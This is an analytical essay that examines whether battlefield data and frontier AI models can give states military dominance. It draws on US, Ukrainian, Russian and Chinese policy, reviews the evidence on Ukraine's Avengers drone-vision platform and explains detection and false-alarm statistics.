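# Combat data and frontier AI models as sources of military dominance

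## The claim and what its terms mean

Combat data are the records that armed forces and intelligence services make in real operations, such as drone video, sensor readings, intercepted signals, locations and strike results. Engineers use them to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, including programs that pick out a tank in a video frame or steer a drone into it. Military staffs also give these records to general-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots, and use the answers in planning. Officials in the United States, Ukraine and Russia now treat the records and the models as strategic assets. The boldest of them come close to claiming that whoever controls the best data and models will dominate the security environment.

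### How officials put it

Secretary Pete Hegseth made the American case in a memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He lists America's "core asymmetric advantages", meaning strengths that its adversaries lack. Most are commercial (computing power, model innovation, entrepreneurs and capital markets). The last is "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of military and intelligence operations, which he writes no other military can replicate. He expects AI to redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade and calls the change a race in which "speed wins". He considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning fielding AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. He also wants the military to have frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, within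 30 days of their public release.

Hegseth acknowledges that the data do not yet have this effect. In a speech three days later, reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he complained that the department was "underutilizing this advantage" and that too much of its data was "stranded" in separate programs and databases. The memo contains orders to open them up, on the grounds that a data advantage is "meaningless" if developers and operators cannot exploit it.

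Officials other than Hegseth share the idea. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that his strategy has much in common with its 2023 predecessor under President Biden, which also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial frontier models. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, expects data and the efficiency of AI and autonomy to define future conflict, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force described data and AI as "strategic assets" for keeping air and space dominance, in the US Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. The Navy followed in July with a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", which its acting secretary, Hung Cao,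 promised would let the service "out-learn and out-fight any adversary" (US Navy, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026). The office that Hegseth put in charge of his strategy also has a more ambitious name. It was the Chief Digital and AI Office in January and is now the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered a change (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

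In Ukraine the claim comes from people in the middle of a war. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, described the country's combat data as one of its "cards" in negotiations with other states, Hunder of Reuters reported that month. In March the government cleared the way for allies to train AI models on the data. Fedorov said at the time that Ukraine must "defeat russia in every technological cycle", as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence quoted him in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*; UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* has "outperform" instead of "defeat". He presumably meant a cycle in which one side fields a device, the other finds a countermeasure, and both start again. President Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July after six months in office, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Fedorov out as Ukraine's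 defense minister in major government shake-up*. Yevhen Khmara, a former special-forces commander, replaced him on 20 July, according to Orlova's *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine's Defense Ministry* (2026). The ministry remained interested in AI under Khmara, who signed a letter of intent with Denmark in November on strategic cooperation in defence AI, Ukrinform reported in *Україна і Данія співпрацюватимуть у сфері штучного інтелекту для оборони* (2026).

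Danylo Tsvok made the most explicit Ukrainian statement of the claim in June 2026, when he headed the defence ministry's three-month-old AI centre. In an interview with Reuters, he predicted that the system which has more data, understands them better and proposes solutions "will gain the advantage over the other" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). That system is still a plan. Ukraine already uses AI to fly drones at targets, help plan operations and analyse Russian missile attacks. Tsvok expects such tools to merge into a single network that oversees the battlefield along a 1,200-kilometre front and recommends decisions at every level, from a frontline unit to strategic command. Drones have already shortened the time needed to plan and carry out a strike, a process called the "kill chain", and AI would shorten it further. If the fighting goes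 on, Tsvok expects it to become a "war of operating systems" between Ukraine and Russia within three to five years.

Tsvok is more careful than Hegseth. He speaks of gaining the advantage but never says that the better system wins the war, and he says the result depends on how quickly Ukraine builds its tools and how practically it applies them. Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions, but at the end of the interview, as the Cyprus Mail printed it, Tsvok worries that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, whose involvement would then slow decisions down. He does not yet know how commanders would keep up.

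Russia's defence ministry has made the most modest claim of the three. In October 2026 it announced a service that gives drone developers prepared video of drone strikes for training military neural networks. More than 40 organisations had already connected to it. The ministry said the service is meant to make the armed forces more resilient and adaptable, according to Xinhua's report *В России создали платформу для обучения нейросетей военного назначения* (2026).

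### Operational data and the models that use them

"Operational data" is the broader name for records from real operations, and it covers very different collections. Hegseth uses it to mean twenty years of American military and intelligence files, which he does not itemise. Ukraine's collection includes systematically logged combat statistics and millions of hours of drone footage. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, the UK government's August 2026 announcement of British access to part of that collection, describes thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors that capture tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones.

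Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that foreign companies and governments want real combat footage because models need it to recognise patterns, shapes and the behaviour of people and machines on a battlefield. For example, ordinary photographs of vehicles look nothing like an image of one half under trees at dusk, taken from above by a cheap infrared camera and sent over a jammed video link.

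A raw recording is of limited use for training a model until people or software have marked what it shows. An annotator draws a box around a vehicle and assigns it a category, which turns the frame into labelled data. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says it has millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Annotators have to apply the categories consistently, because a model cannot learn a distinction that they draw in different places. For this reason, the Russian ministry built a single classification scheme for its video archive.

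The program that learns from these frames is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. An image enters as a grid of numbers. The network multiplies and adds them, layer after layer, using its weights, and produces a probability for each category. At the start the weights are more or less random and so are the answers. Training repeats one step many times: show the network a labelled frame, measure its error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. A common measure of error is

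L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the frame shows a tank and the network puts the probability of "tank" at 0.2, the error is 1.61; at 0.9 it would be only 0.11. Each weight w then changes according to

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w.

The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how much the error changes when that weight changes slightly, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A network that must also locate the tank learns to do so in the same way, from boxes that annotators drew.

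After training on enough frames, the network usually does well on new images that resemble its training images. A new season, a different camera or a new kind of camouflage can make the images too different, and accuracy then usually falls. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and the data encountered in use "distribution shift".

A vision model of this sort can have just a few million weights, small enough to fit on an inexpensive chip aboard the drone, where it can keep working after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. It can only find objects in its categories.

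A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is also a neural network, but it is enormous and runs in data centres. Its makers train it on huge collections of text, code and images, most of them civilian. Much of that training consists of predicting the next fragment of text, which requires no labelled combat video. The trained model is a general tool that can summarise intelligence reports, compare plans or write software. US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) take the operation as proof that AI is now central to American warfighting.

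Operational data therefore shape the drone's vision model during training, whereas a frontier model mostly receives them in use, as material to analyse, although a developer can also train it further on military records. This is why one country can have a data lead, meaning better data than a rival has for the same task, while another has a model lead, meaning more capable models for that task. Ukraine has footage that its allies want and runs some of its analysis on Palantir's systems. In the August agreement, Britain offered its universities and AI companies in return for access to the footage.

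### Advantage, dominance and decisive strategic advantage

Hegseth uses "dominance" throughout his memo, from the heading to the last sentence, but never defines it. The closest thing to a definition is the promise in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". But a country can be ahead of everyone else and still be unable to overpower any of its main rivals, so these two senses of "dominance" need separate definitions.

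A strategic advantage is an edge large enough to change what a state can achieve against a rival by force or threat. Ukraine gained one in the western Black Sea in 2023, despite having almost no large warships. Its missiles and naval drones drove much of Russia's fleet from Sevastopol to ports farther east, and merchant ships could again carry grain out of Odesa, although Russia kept bombing Ukraine's ports.

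Dominance is a strategic advantage so large that the rival cannot effectively resist. The American-led coalition had this advantage in the air over Iraq in early 1991, when Iraqi pilots flew more than a hundred aircraft to Iran to save them from destruction and the coalition could bomb almost at will. This dominance was temporary and over a single opponent, and Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power for twelve years after the war.

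A decisive strategic advantage is dominance that its holder could make lasting and worldwide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase into debates about AI with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). There is no clear historical case, but a state would have such an advantage if it could find and destroy every rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, and then detect and stop any attempt to rebuild them.

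### The argument in five premises

None of the officials sets out the reasoning from data and models to dominance in full. Reconstructed, it needs five premises.

1. Operational data and frontier models improve military performance.
2. Both are scarce, so that rivals cannot simply acquire equivalents.
3. A state that holds a lead in them can keep it long enough to matter.
4. That lead translates into winning.
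5. All this holds even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

If all five are true, whoever controls battlefield data and the most capable models will dominate the security environment.

The official statements support these steps unevenly. Hegseth asserts scarcity when he writes that no other military can replicate America's data. He treats data and models differently on whether a lead lasts. His memo presents the data as a standing possession, but the models as needing replacement within a month of each new release. Fedorov's phrase "every technological cycle" likewise implies a lead that Ukraine must win repeatedly. A rival can catch up by gathering its own footage, downloading an open-weight model (one that anyone can run without the maker's continuing consent), or distilling a better model, which means training its own model on that model's outputs.

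Nobody offers much argument that a lead would bring victory, or any argument that it would bring dominance over a nuclear-armed state. Neither Hegseth's memo nor Tsvok's interview mentions nuclear weapons. Hegseth also names no adversary, though GovCIO Media reads the memo as partly a response to China's military build-up. China and Russia both have nuclear arsenals and some second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first attack. A country seeking dominance over either would have to overcome that capability.

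An argument of this form relies on all its premises being true. If, for illustration, someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The chance that the first two are true is 64 per cent.

Many weaker conclusions require only some of the five premises, and much actual policy rests on those conclusions. If data and models improve performance, an army has reason to record, label and use its sensor data, whatever its rivals do. If the data are also scarce, their owner can bargain with them, which is all that Fedorov's talk of "cards" requires. Tsvok's forecast also requires a lead that lasts for some months or years and an effect on the battlefield, but it could still be correct if the war ended in a stalemate. Dominance over a state without nuclear weapons requires the first four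 premises, and dominance over a nuclear power requires all five. A decisive strategic advantage would require stronger versions of them, in which the lead is permanent and holds over every rival at once.

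## How combat recordings become military capability

The first of the five premises is that operational data and frontier models improve military performance. Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training vision models on combat footage, is a good case for checking the claim about data, because Ukraine has published more about how the platform works than armies usually do about such systems.

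Volunteers started the project in 2022 to find out where Russian columns were heading. They collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads, marked the vehicles in it and trained models on the result. After the Russian retreat from northern Ukraine, few Russian vehicles still moved freely along such roads, and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone video, which came from many angles, at many resolutions and in far greater quantity. It now works within the ministry's DELTA project, the digital map on which Ukrainian units share what they see, and gets most of its new footage through it. The fullest account of the team's work is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian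 officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

### From video to labelled frames

Recording is the easy step, since drone pilots already need the video to fly. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system separate from Avengers, combines the feeds of more than 15,000 drone crews. The team built it so that commanders could see all the nearby feeds on one screen, and only later realised that the video was worth keeping. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters that OCHI had stored 2 million hours of video since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day, according to ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone software on another collection of 500,000 hours.

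The labelled Avengers dataset holds five million frames, according to the defence ministry's August 2026 release *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. That is about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. At the same rate, OCHI's archive would hold some 216 billion frames, or more than 40,000 for each labelled frame in Avengers. The collections are different, so the ratio only gives a sense of scale.

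The volume of unused footage exaggerates how much useful training data is wasted. A drone that hovers over a parked lorry for ten minutes records 18,000 pictures of the same lorry, and a model learns very little from any after the first. Many other hours of footage show empty fields. Five million frames from tens of thousands of flights could easily be more useful for training than fifty million from a few hundred.

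Somebody still has to find the useful moments in the footage. VEZHA, the part of DELTA that carries live drone video, uses AI to rank the feeds by how much is happening in them, so a reconnaissance flight over nearly empty ground ranks low. Several operators can watch one feed and log what they see, such as a tank's position or an artillery strike, with a screenshot attached to the map. These logs are presumably also useful for choosing which frames to label.

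Labelling was the bottleneck at first. In 2022 the team found no commercial product that could pick out Russian equipment in drone footage. Training models to help its annotators required a large annotated dataset, so people had to label the first rounds by hand. The ministry had too few people for this, and volunteers and private companies helped. Because so many groups were involved, the team wrote common rules on matters such as resolution, season and metadata (the time, place and equipment details attached to a recording). CSIS calls the result a "universal military data set", from which developers can filter smaller sets for particular jobs.

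If an annotator needs 30 seconds per frame, labelling five million frames takes about 42,000 hours, or some 21 person-years. The ministry says a private company could hardly build a comparable dataset. If the 30-second figure is roughly right, the hours of work are a smaller obstacle than getting the footage and finding people who can tell one armoured vehicle from another in a blurred thermal image.

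Engineers can also use unlabelled video to train a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and then need fewer labelled frames to teach it the military categories. Dmitriev also wants AI to study the trajectories and angles at which weapons work best. To train a model for that, somebody has to record whether each strike hit or missed. His prediction that 2 million hours would turn an AI into "something supernatural" leaves out this step.

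### Training, and the drone's small computer

Engineers need to test a model on pictures it was not trained on before they can trust it. The Avengers team therefore keeps a separate validation dataset. For a model meant to find a certain Russian tank, this dataset includes the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. If frames from one flight were in both the training and validation datasets, the model would be tested on near-copies of its training pictures, and its score would be too high.

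The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single model for everything. A manufacturer can ask for frames that match its drone's altitude, camera and resolution, and train on them inside the ministry's protected environment without direct access to the sensitive databases behind them. A sister platform for drones that hunt other drones has visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Russia's Shahed attack drones, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

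Then the model has to fit on the drone. Programs usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. A common way to shrink a network is to replace each weight w with a whole number q between −127 and 127, multiplied by a scale s that many weights share:

w ≈ s · q.

The whole number needs only 8 bits, so a network of five million weights shrinks from 20 megabytes to about 5, and a cheap chip can do the arithmetic faster and with less power. The rounding introduces small errors, which is a reason to test the compressed version again. At 30 frames a second, the chip has only 33 milliseconds to process each picture. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers almost a metre in that time.

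The hardware for this is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. It fits where a drone's front camera normally sits. Another company, ZIR System, makes one the size of a bar of soap, although adapting it to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. Power consumption still matters, so one of the first British projects under the Avengers agreement concerns low-power AI chips for unmanned systems (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

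In the air, the software can either steer the drone to a target the pilot has chosen, which is called last-mile navigation, or find the target as well. In a demonstration of last-mile navigation that The Fourth Law gave to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the onboard computer took over the flight. When the software also finds the target, the drone enters an assigned area, searches for objects in its categories and acts on its mission instructions. The ministry lists both among the common uses of models trained on Avengers data.

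The flights produce new recordings, and the cycle starts again, which can be quick. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses a neural network to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, Zvook's team needs about a week to record enough examples, and then updates the software on all its stations remotely. If both a vision model and the human operators overlook a vehicle, it never gets a label, so the next version of the model can't learn from the mistake. This may be why the vision team concentrates on small objects in poor footage, where people miss most.

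### The rise in strike success

According to the CSIS study, last-mile navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures come from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct, which carries some weight because some of them saw the results every day. But CSIS reports no controlled test of comparable crews attacking comparable targets with and without the software, and some of the interviewees' companies sell it. The drop from eight or nine drones to one or two fits the success rates well (at 12 per cent, a crew needs about eight drones on average), but it probably comes from the same people and so adds little independent evidence.

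There are other reasons to think the typical gain is smaller. Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. For those pilots, a success rate of 70–80 per cent would be about twice as good, rather than the three to four times that CSIS gives as the general effect. AI drones were also rare in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI. If the first ones went to the best units, part of the improvement came from the units' skill rather than the AI.

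It is also unclear which flights the percentages cover. If they cover every launch, the improvement is very large. If they cover only drones that got close enough to lock on, and half of all drones never do, the success rate per launch is 35–40 per cent. A success means a hit within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably strike the tank, but perhaps not where it would do serious damage.

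The gain may well be real and large, but probably not much of it comes from combat data. CSIS attributes the low success of ordinary drones to jamming, hills and buildings that block the radio signal, a two-to-three-second delay in the link, and the difficulty of hitting moving targets. Portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, where the pilot needs the link most, but a drone that steers itself over this last stretch no longer needs the link.

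To do that, the drone has to follow a patch of the image that a person has already chosen. A simple tracker stores the patch T and, in each new frame I, looks for the shift d that makes

Σₓ [I(x + d) − T(x)]²

as small as possible, where x runs over the pixels of the patch. In other words, it finds the place where the picture has changed least. The formula contains no trained weights, and it works equally well on a tank or a cow. Real products are more sophisticated. The Fourth Law uses a neural network to keep the target's outline accurate, and examples from combat may improve that. Still, tracking has largely civilian origins. The American company Skydio first developed its version for consumer drones that filmed athletes.

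The Institute for the Study of War noted in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing the signal, but relied on people to tell targets apart. The strike figures are therefore good evidence for putting a computer on the drone, but weak evidence for the value of a large archive.

Engineers also learned from the war what goes wrong at the front. Skydio's older drone used fixed radio frequencies and failed against Russian jamming in 2022. The company's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine, and its next model can resist jamming and fly without GPS. What they learned there may have been more useful to them than labelled video.

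### Seventy per cent of what?

Detection depends more directly on data. The ministry says that its system, trained on the Avengers dataset, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. If the average stream lasted half an hour, that would be 50,000 hours of video a month, enough to occupy about 300 people full-time. Even if the system misses 30 per cent of targets, it is very useful for footage that would otherwise go unwatched.

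But the meaning of the 70 per cent has changed between statements. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, written by the ministry, says the system recognises and classifies 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment, in as little as 2.2 seconds. In October 2025 the then defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, spoke of 70 per cent accuracy in detecting "unique equipment units", with night-time detection still in development, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). By August 2026 the figure covered "all enemy targets", day and night.

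"Unique units" could make a big difference. It may mean that the system gets credit for a tank if it spots it in any frame of the video. Take a poor detector that recognises the tank in only one frame out of ten. If it gets twelve independent looks, its chance of spotting the tank at least once is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72.

The example shows how a weak detector can reach 70 per cent by this measure, although real looks are far from independent because successive frames are so alike. In *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the ministry gave an earlier figure, crediting Avengers with detecting 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. That would be more than 600,000 a year, so the total presumably includes the same vehicles many times over.

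The percentage has also stayed the same for more than a year. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* traces it to a ministry report from 2025, and gives an older count of 50,000 video streams a month. More data may have brought no improvement, or the system may have improved while the ministry gave it harder work, adding night footage, infantry and flying targets to the vehicles. The published numbers fit both explanations, so they don't show whether more combat data makes better detectors.

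The ministry could settle much of this by describing its test. It has not said how many videos the test covered, who decided which targets were really there, whether the 70 per cent comes from the validation dataset, or how many targets human analysts find in the same footage. The outside review that it publicised in *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling* examined more than 160 information-security requirements, not the accuracy of target detection.

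Even a well-documented 70 per cent would not show how much the combat data contributed. To measure that, the Avengers team could train the same network twice, once with the combat frames and once with only public images, and compare the two on the same hidden test. The team has everything it needs for this, but no such result is public. The indirect evidence is mixed. ZIR trained its model on open-source data, and CSIS reports that it identifies infantry, trucks, artillery, air-defence systems and tanks, and locks on from a kilometre away. However, open-source data can include footage that soldiers posted on social media, so it need not be civilian. Zvook is the clearest evidence that combat data matters. Its team has to record a new type of drone before the network can recognise it, and recordings of a Russian weapon in flight are hard to get outside the war.

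Even if the ministry's numbers are exactly right, I think this evidence shows only that combat data clearly help with detection, and outsiders cannot estimate by how much.

### What a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would mean

A detector that raises an alarm at everything will find every target, so the 70 per cent figure has to be read alongside a measure of false alarms. The only one in circulation comes from *Украина открыла Западу пять миллионов кадров с фронта* (2026), the Belarusian news site Charter97's Russian-language summary of a New York Times article about Avengers. It gives the share of false positives as under 5 per cent but does not specify what the 5 per cent is a share of.

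If a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 20 are targets and 980 are things like tractors, wrecks and sheds, a detector that catches 70 per cent of targets will find 14. The number of false alarms depends on how the false-alarm rate is defined, even if the rate is 5 per cent under both definitions.

| | 5% of alarms are false | 5% of non-targets cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets found | 14 | 14 |
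| False alarms | 0.7 | 49 |
| All alarms | 14.7 | 63 |
| Share of alarms that are wrong | 5% | 78% |

In the first case an alarm is nearly always right, and in the second it is usually wrong. The difference comes from the rarity of targets. If r is the share of targets that the detector finds, f the share of non-targets that set it off, and b the share of all objects that are targets, then the share of alarms that are right is

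r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)].

With r = 0.7, f = 0.05 and b = 0.02, 22 per cent of the detector's detections are real targets. On a test set in which half of the objects are targets, the figure would be 93 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly report excellent results from a collection full of tanks and then see the detector fail over ordinary countryside. For 95 per cent of its detections there to be correct, it would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one non-target in 1,300.

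Charter97's phrase, "доля ложных срабатываний", literally means "the share of false alarms", which slightly favours the first definition, but Russian-speaking engineers also use it for the second. The 5 per cent could also refer to frames of video. At 30 frames a second, that could mean more than one false alarm every second, unless the software waits for an object to appear in several frames in a row. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook and does not define it either. Ukraine keeps many radars off until Zvook raises an alert, to hide them from Russian attacks. This would make little sense if every hundred passing cars and birds set off one or two alerts, which suggests that the 1.6 per cent does not mean that.

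The 70 and 5 per cent figures may also come from different detector settings. Detectors give each object a score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A stricter setting causes fewer false alarms but misses more targets. A ministry could therefore reach 70 per cent at one setting and 5 per cent at another without achieving both at once.

The harm from false alarms depends on whether a person checks them. Even in the bad case, the system helps an analyst, because checking 63 objects is much less work than checking 1,000. A drone that picks its own target has no analyst to discard the 49 false alarms. Such drones are already in use. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, and the wreckage showed that it had selected the target itself with an AI system, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*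 (2026). Charter97 reports that Ukraine hopes to field its own fully autonomous weapons in 2027.

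## Who holds combat data and on what terms

The second premise is that combat data is scarce. Hegseth is right that no other military can replicate America's records, but the same is true of every military's records, because none can refight another's wars. To give America dominance, its records must also be better than a rival's for the same task. A huge archive of data on other tasks will not help much.

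Four countries matter most here, and they have recorded very different things.

| Holder | Main records | Opponent they show | How usable they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Surveillance and intelligence from two decades of operations | Mostly insurgents and weaker states | Very large, but scattered, and ships save little of their sensor data |
| Russia | Drone video from Ukraine | Ukrainian forces, with many Western weapons | One labelling scheme; size unknown |
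| China | Exercises, equipment tests, surveys | None in a recent major war | Much of it idle or in incompatible formats |
| Ukraine | Drone video, sensor readings and logged strikes since 2022 | Russian forces | Five million labelled frames and far more raw video |

### American records of weaker opponents

*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that most American combat data come from overhead surveillance and from operations against much weaker opponents. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones could circle for hours above people who could rarely shoot them down or jam the video link. That footage is suitable for training a model to follow a pickup truck through a town from several kilometres up. A cheap drone with a poor camera, flying low over a trench line near enemy jammers, produces very different footage.

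The 2026 war with Iran added records of fighting a better-armed opponent. But the United States and its Gulf partners presumably had little experience with Iran's Shahed drones, since they asked Ukraine for help against them. Ukraine had been fighting the drones for years.

American forces also fail to save much of the data they could record. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and the chief technology officer of the Naval Surface Forces says the service captures "minuscule percentages" of it, too little to train any model. OCHI, the Ukrainian video system, adds five or six terabytes a day, a volume the Navy could match by saving 4 per cent of its sensor data. Comparing volumes overstates how much combat data the Navy could collect, since most of its readings presumably show empty sea and friendly ships.

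Hegseth's January memo covers data that exist but that other parts of the department cannot reach, so it does not help with sensor readings that a ship never saved. The Department of War gave its components 30 days to hand their data catalogues to the AI office, which may now order the release of any departmental data to a cleared user with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses the office's request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the dispute or take it to the deputy secretary. A May 2021 memorandum had already made the catalogues compulsory, so the new demand suggests that compliance was patchy.

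Labelling is a smaller obstacle for the United States, because it can pay for the work. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence services, gave the Virginia company Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*. At an assumed $100 per hour, the full sum would buy about seven million hours of labelling, some 170 times the 42,000 hours needed to label the Avengers frames at 30 seconds each. But the United States lacks its own recordings of a large modern land war.

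### Russia has filmed the same war

A service that Russia's defence ministry announced in October 2026 holds video of strikes by small first-person-view drones, along with footage from multicopters and fixed-wing drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. The ministry plans to put neural networks trained on this footage into combat drones. The 40-odd organisations on the service also upload their results, which the software checks for completeness and format. If those results include new labels, each organisation's work makes the archive more useful to the others.

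The size of Russia's archive is unclear. Ukraine's has a reputation as the richest in the world partly because Ukraine publishes figures. Russia has flown enormous numbers of drones over the same front for just as long.

Ukraine's archive mostly shows Russian vehicles and camouflage, while Russia's shows Ukrainian positions and the Leopard tanks, Bradleys and other Western vehicles that NATO armies would use in a war of their own. A country would therefore prefer the archive that shows the equipment it expects to face. Moscow could offer its footage to China, much as Kyiv offers its own to Britain.

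Russia, the one rival Ukraine has to beat, has an equivalent archive, though Ukraine may well have organised its own better. So combat data are not scarce, in the sense the argument requires, in the war where they matter most.

### China has exercises instead

China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam, long before armies kept digital archives. So its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has to train models on other material. *找准智能化条件下数据治理着力点* (Du Jiyong, Liu Weibin and Song Zhifeng, 2026), an article in the military newspaper PLA Daily, lists records of exercises, equipment tests and battlefield surveys as raw material for military AI models and for rehearsing war plans.

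They complain that a considerable share of this material is "sleeping", and that old systems, incompatible formats and separate "data islands" keep the rest from being shared freely. Hegseth made almost the same complaint about "stranded" American data. Among other remedies, they want the military to review a new AI project's data sources before approving it. They also write that intelligent warfare is to some extent a contest in managing and using data, so they put less weight on merely having it than Hegseth does in his list of advantages.

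Exercises can produce plenty of pictures of tanks, but they are worse at reproducing an enemy who hides to avoid being killed, or who changes jamming frequencies overnight because yesterday's failed. Simulations have a similar weakness because their designers have to know in advance what the enemy might do. China can also collect footage of other countries' wars from the internet, but soldiers mostly post their successes, and the clips usually lack the locations, sensor settings and failed attempts that a developer would want.

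*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a November CSIS study, gives some reason to distrust the PLA's exercise records as well. Its title is a Chinese phrase for the complacency of an army that has not fought for a long time. The study draws partly on interviews with American, Australian, Indian, Japanese, Philippine and Taiwanese operators who had dealt with the PLA directly. It lists falsified training certifications, falsified evaluation reports and invented maintenance logs among the effects of corruption. A model trained on such records to judge which units are ready or which plans work would learn partly from false data. Vision models would be less affected, because rigging an exercise doesn't change what a tank looks like.

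Jones and colleagues also expect the PLA to have trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing unplanned targets. Ukrainian and Russian drone crews do this every day and film themselves doing it. The study deliberately looks for weaknesses, to balance analyses that dwell on China's progress, and its conclusions concern what could go wrong in a war. It also describes China as a formidable military challenge to the United States.

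China's shortage of combat data would probably hurt it most in a land war. In a war over Taiwan, much of the fighting would be at sea, where the United States has little relevant combat data either. American ships have shot down missiles and drones from Yemen and Iran, but no navy has fought a large modern fleet for decades. Training a model on millions of frames of vehicles in Ukrainian fields would not help it much with Chinese destroyers.

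### Ukraine's archive and its rules

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has the largest archive of drone warfare whose size is public. The archive is also unusually well organised. Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told Defense News that soldiers enter the data themselves and the ministry gathers them in one place (*Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move*, 2026). Many records include results. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that DELTA logs more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets every day, or some 2.4 million a year. Ukraine has reasons to overstate this figure while it is at war, but even a fraction of it would be a large record of what worked.

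Other countries can use part of the archive on Ukraine's terms. The cabinet set these out in Resolution No. 310 of 12 March 2026, which the Ukrainian law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. A company sends the ministry a proposal, with proof that it is under no sanctions and has no links to Russia, and the ministry reviews it within 30 days. If the company qualifies, it signs an agreement with the ministry on where and for how long it may use the ministry's software, whether it pays, and how the ministry will monitor it. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, and no company can buy exclusive use of the data.

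The company can then train and test models on the platform, but it may not extract, copy or pass on the footage. Foreign defence ministries can join through a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, offshore zones, states with serious failings in combating money laundering and states under EU restrictions on transfers of military goods. The last exclusion probably covers China, which has been under an EU arms embargo since 1989.

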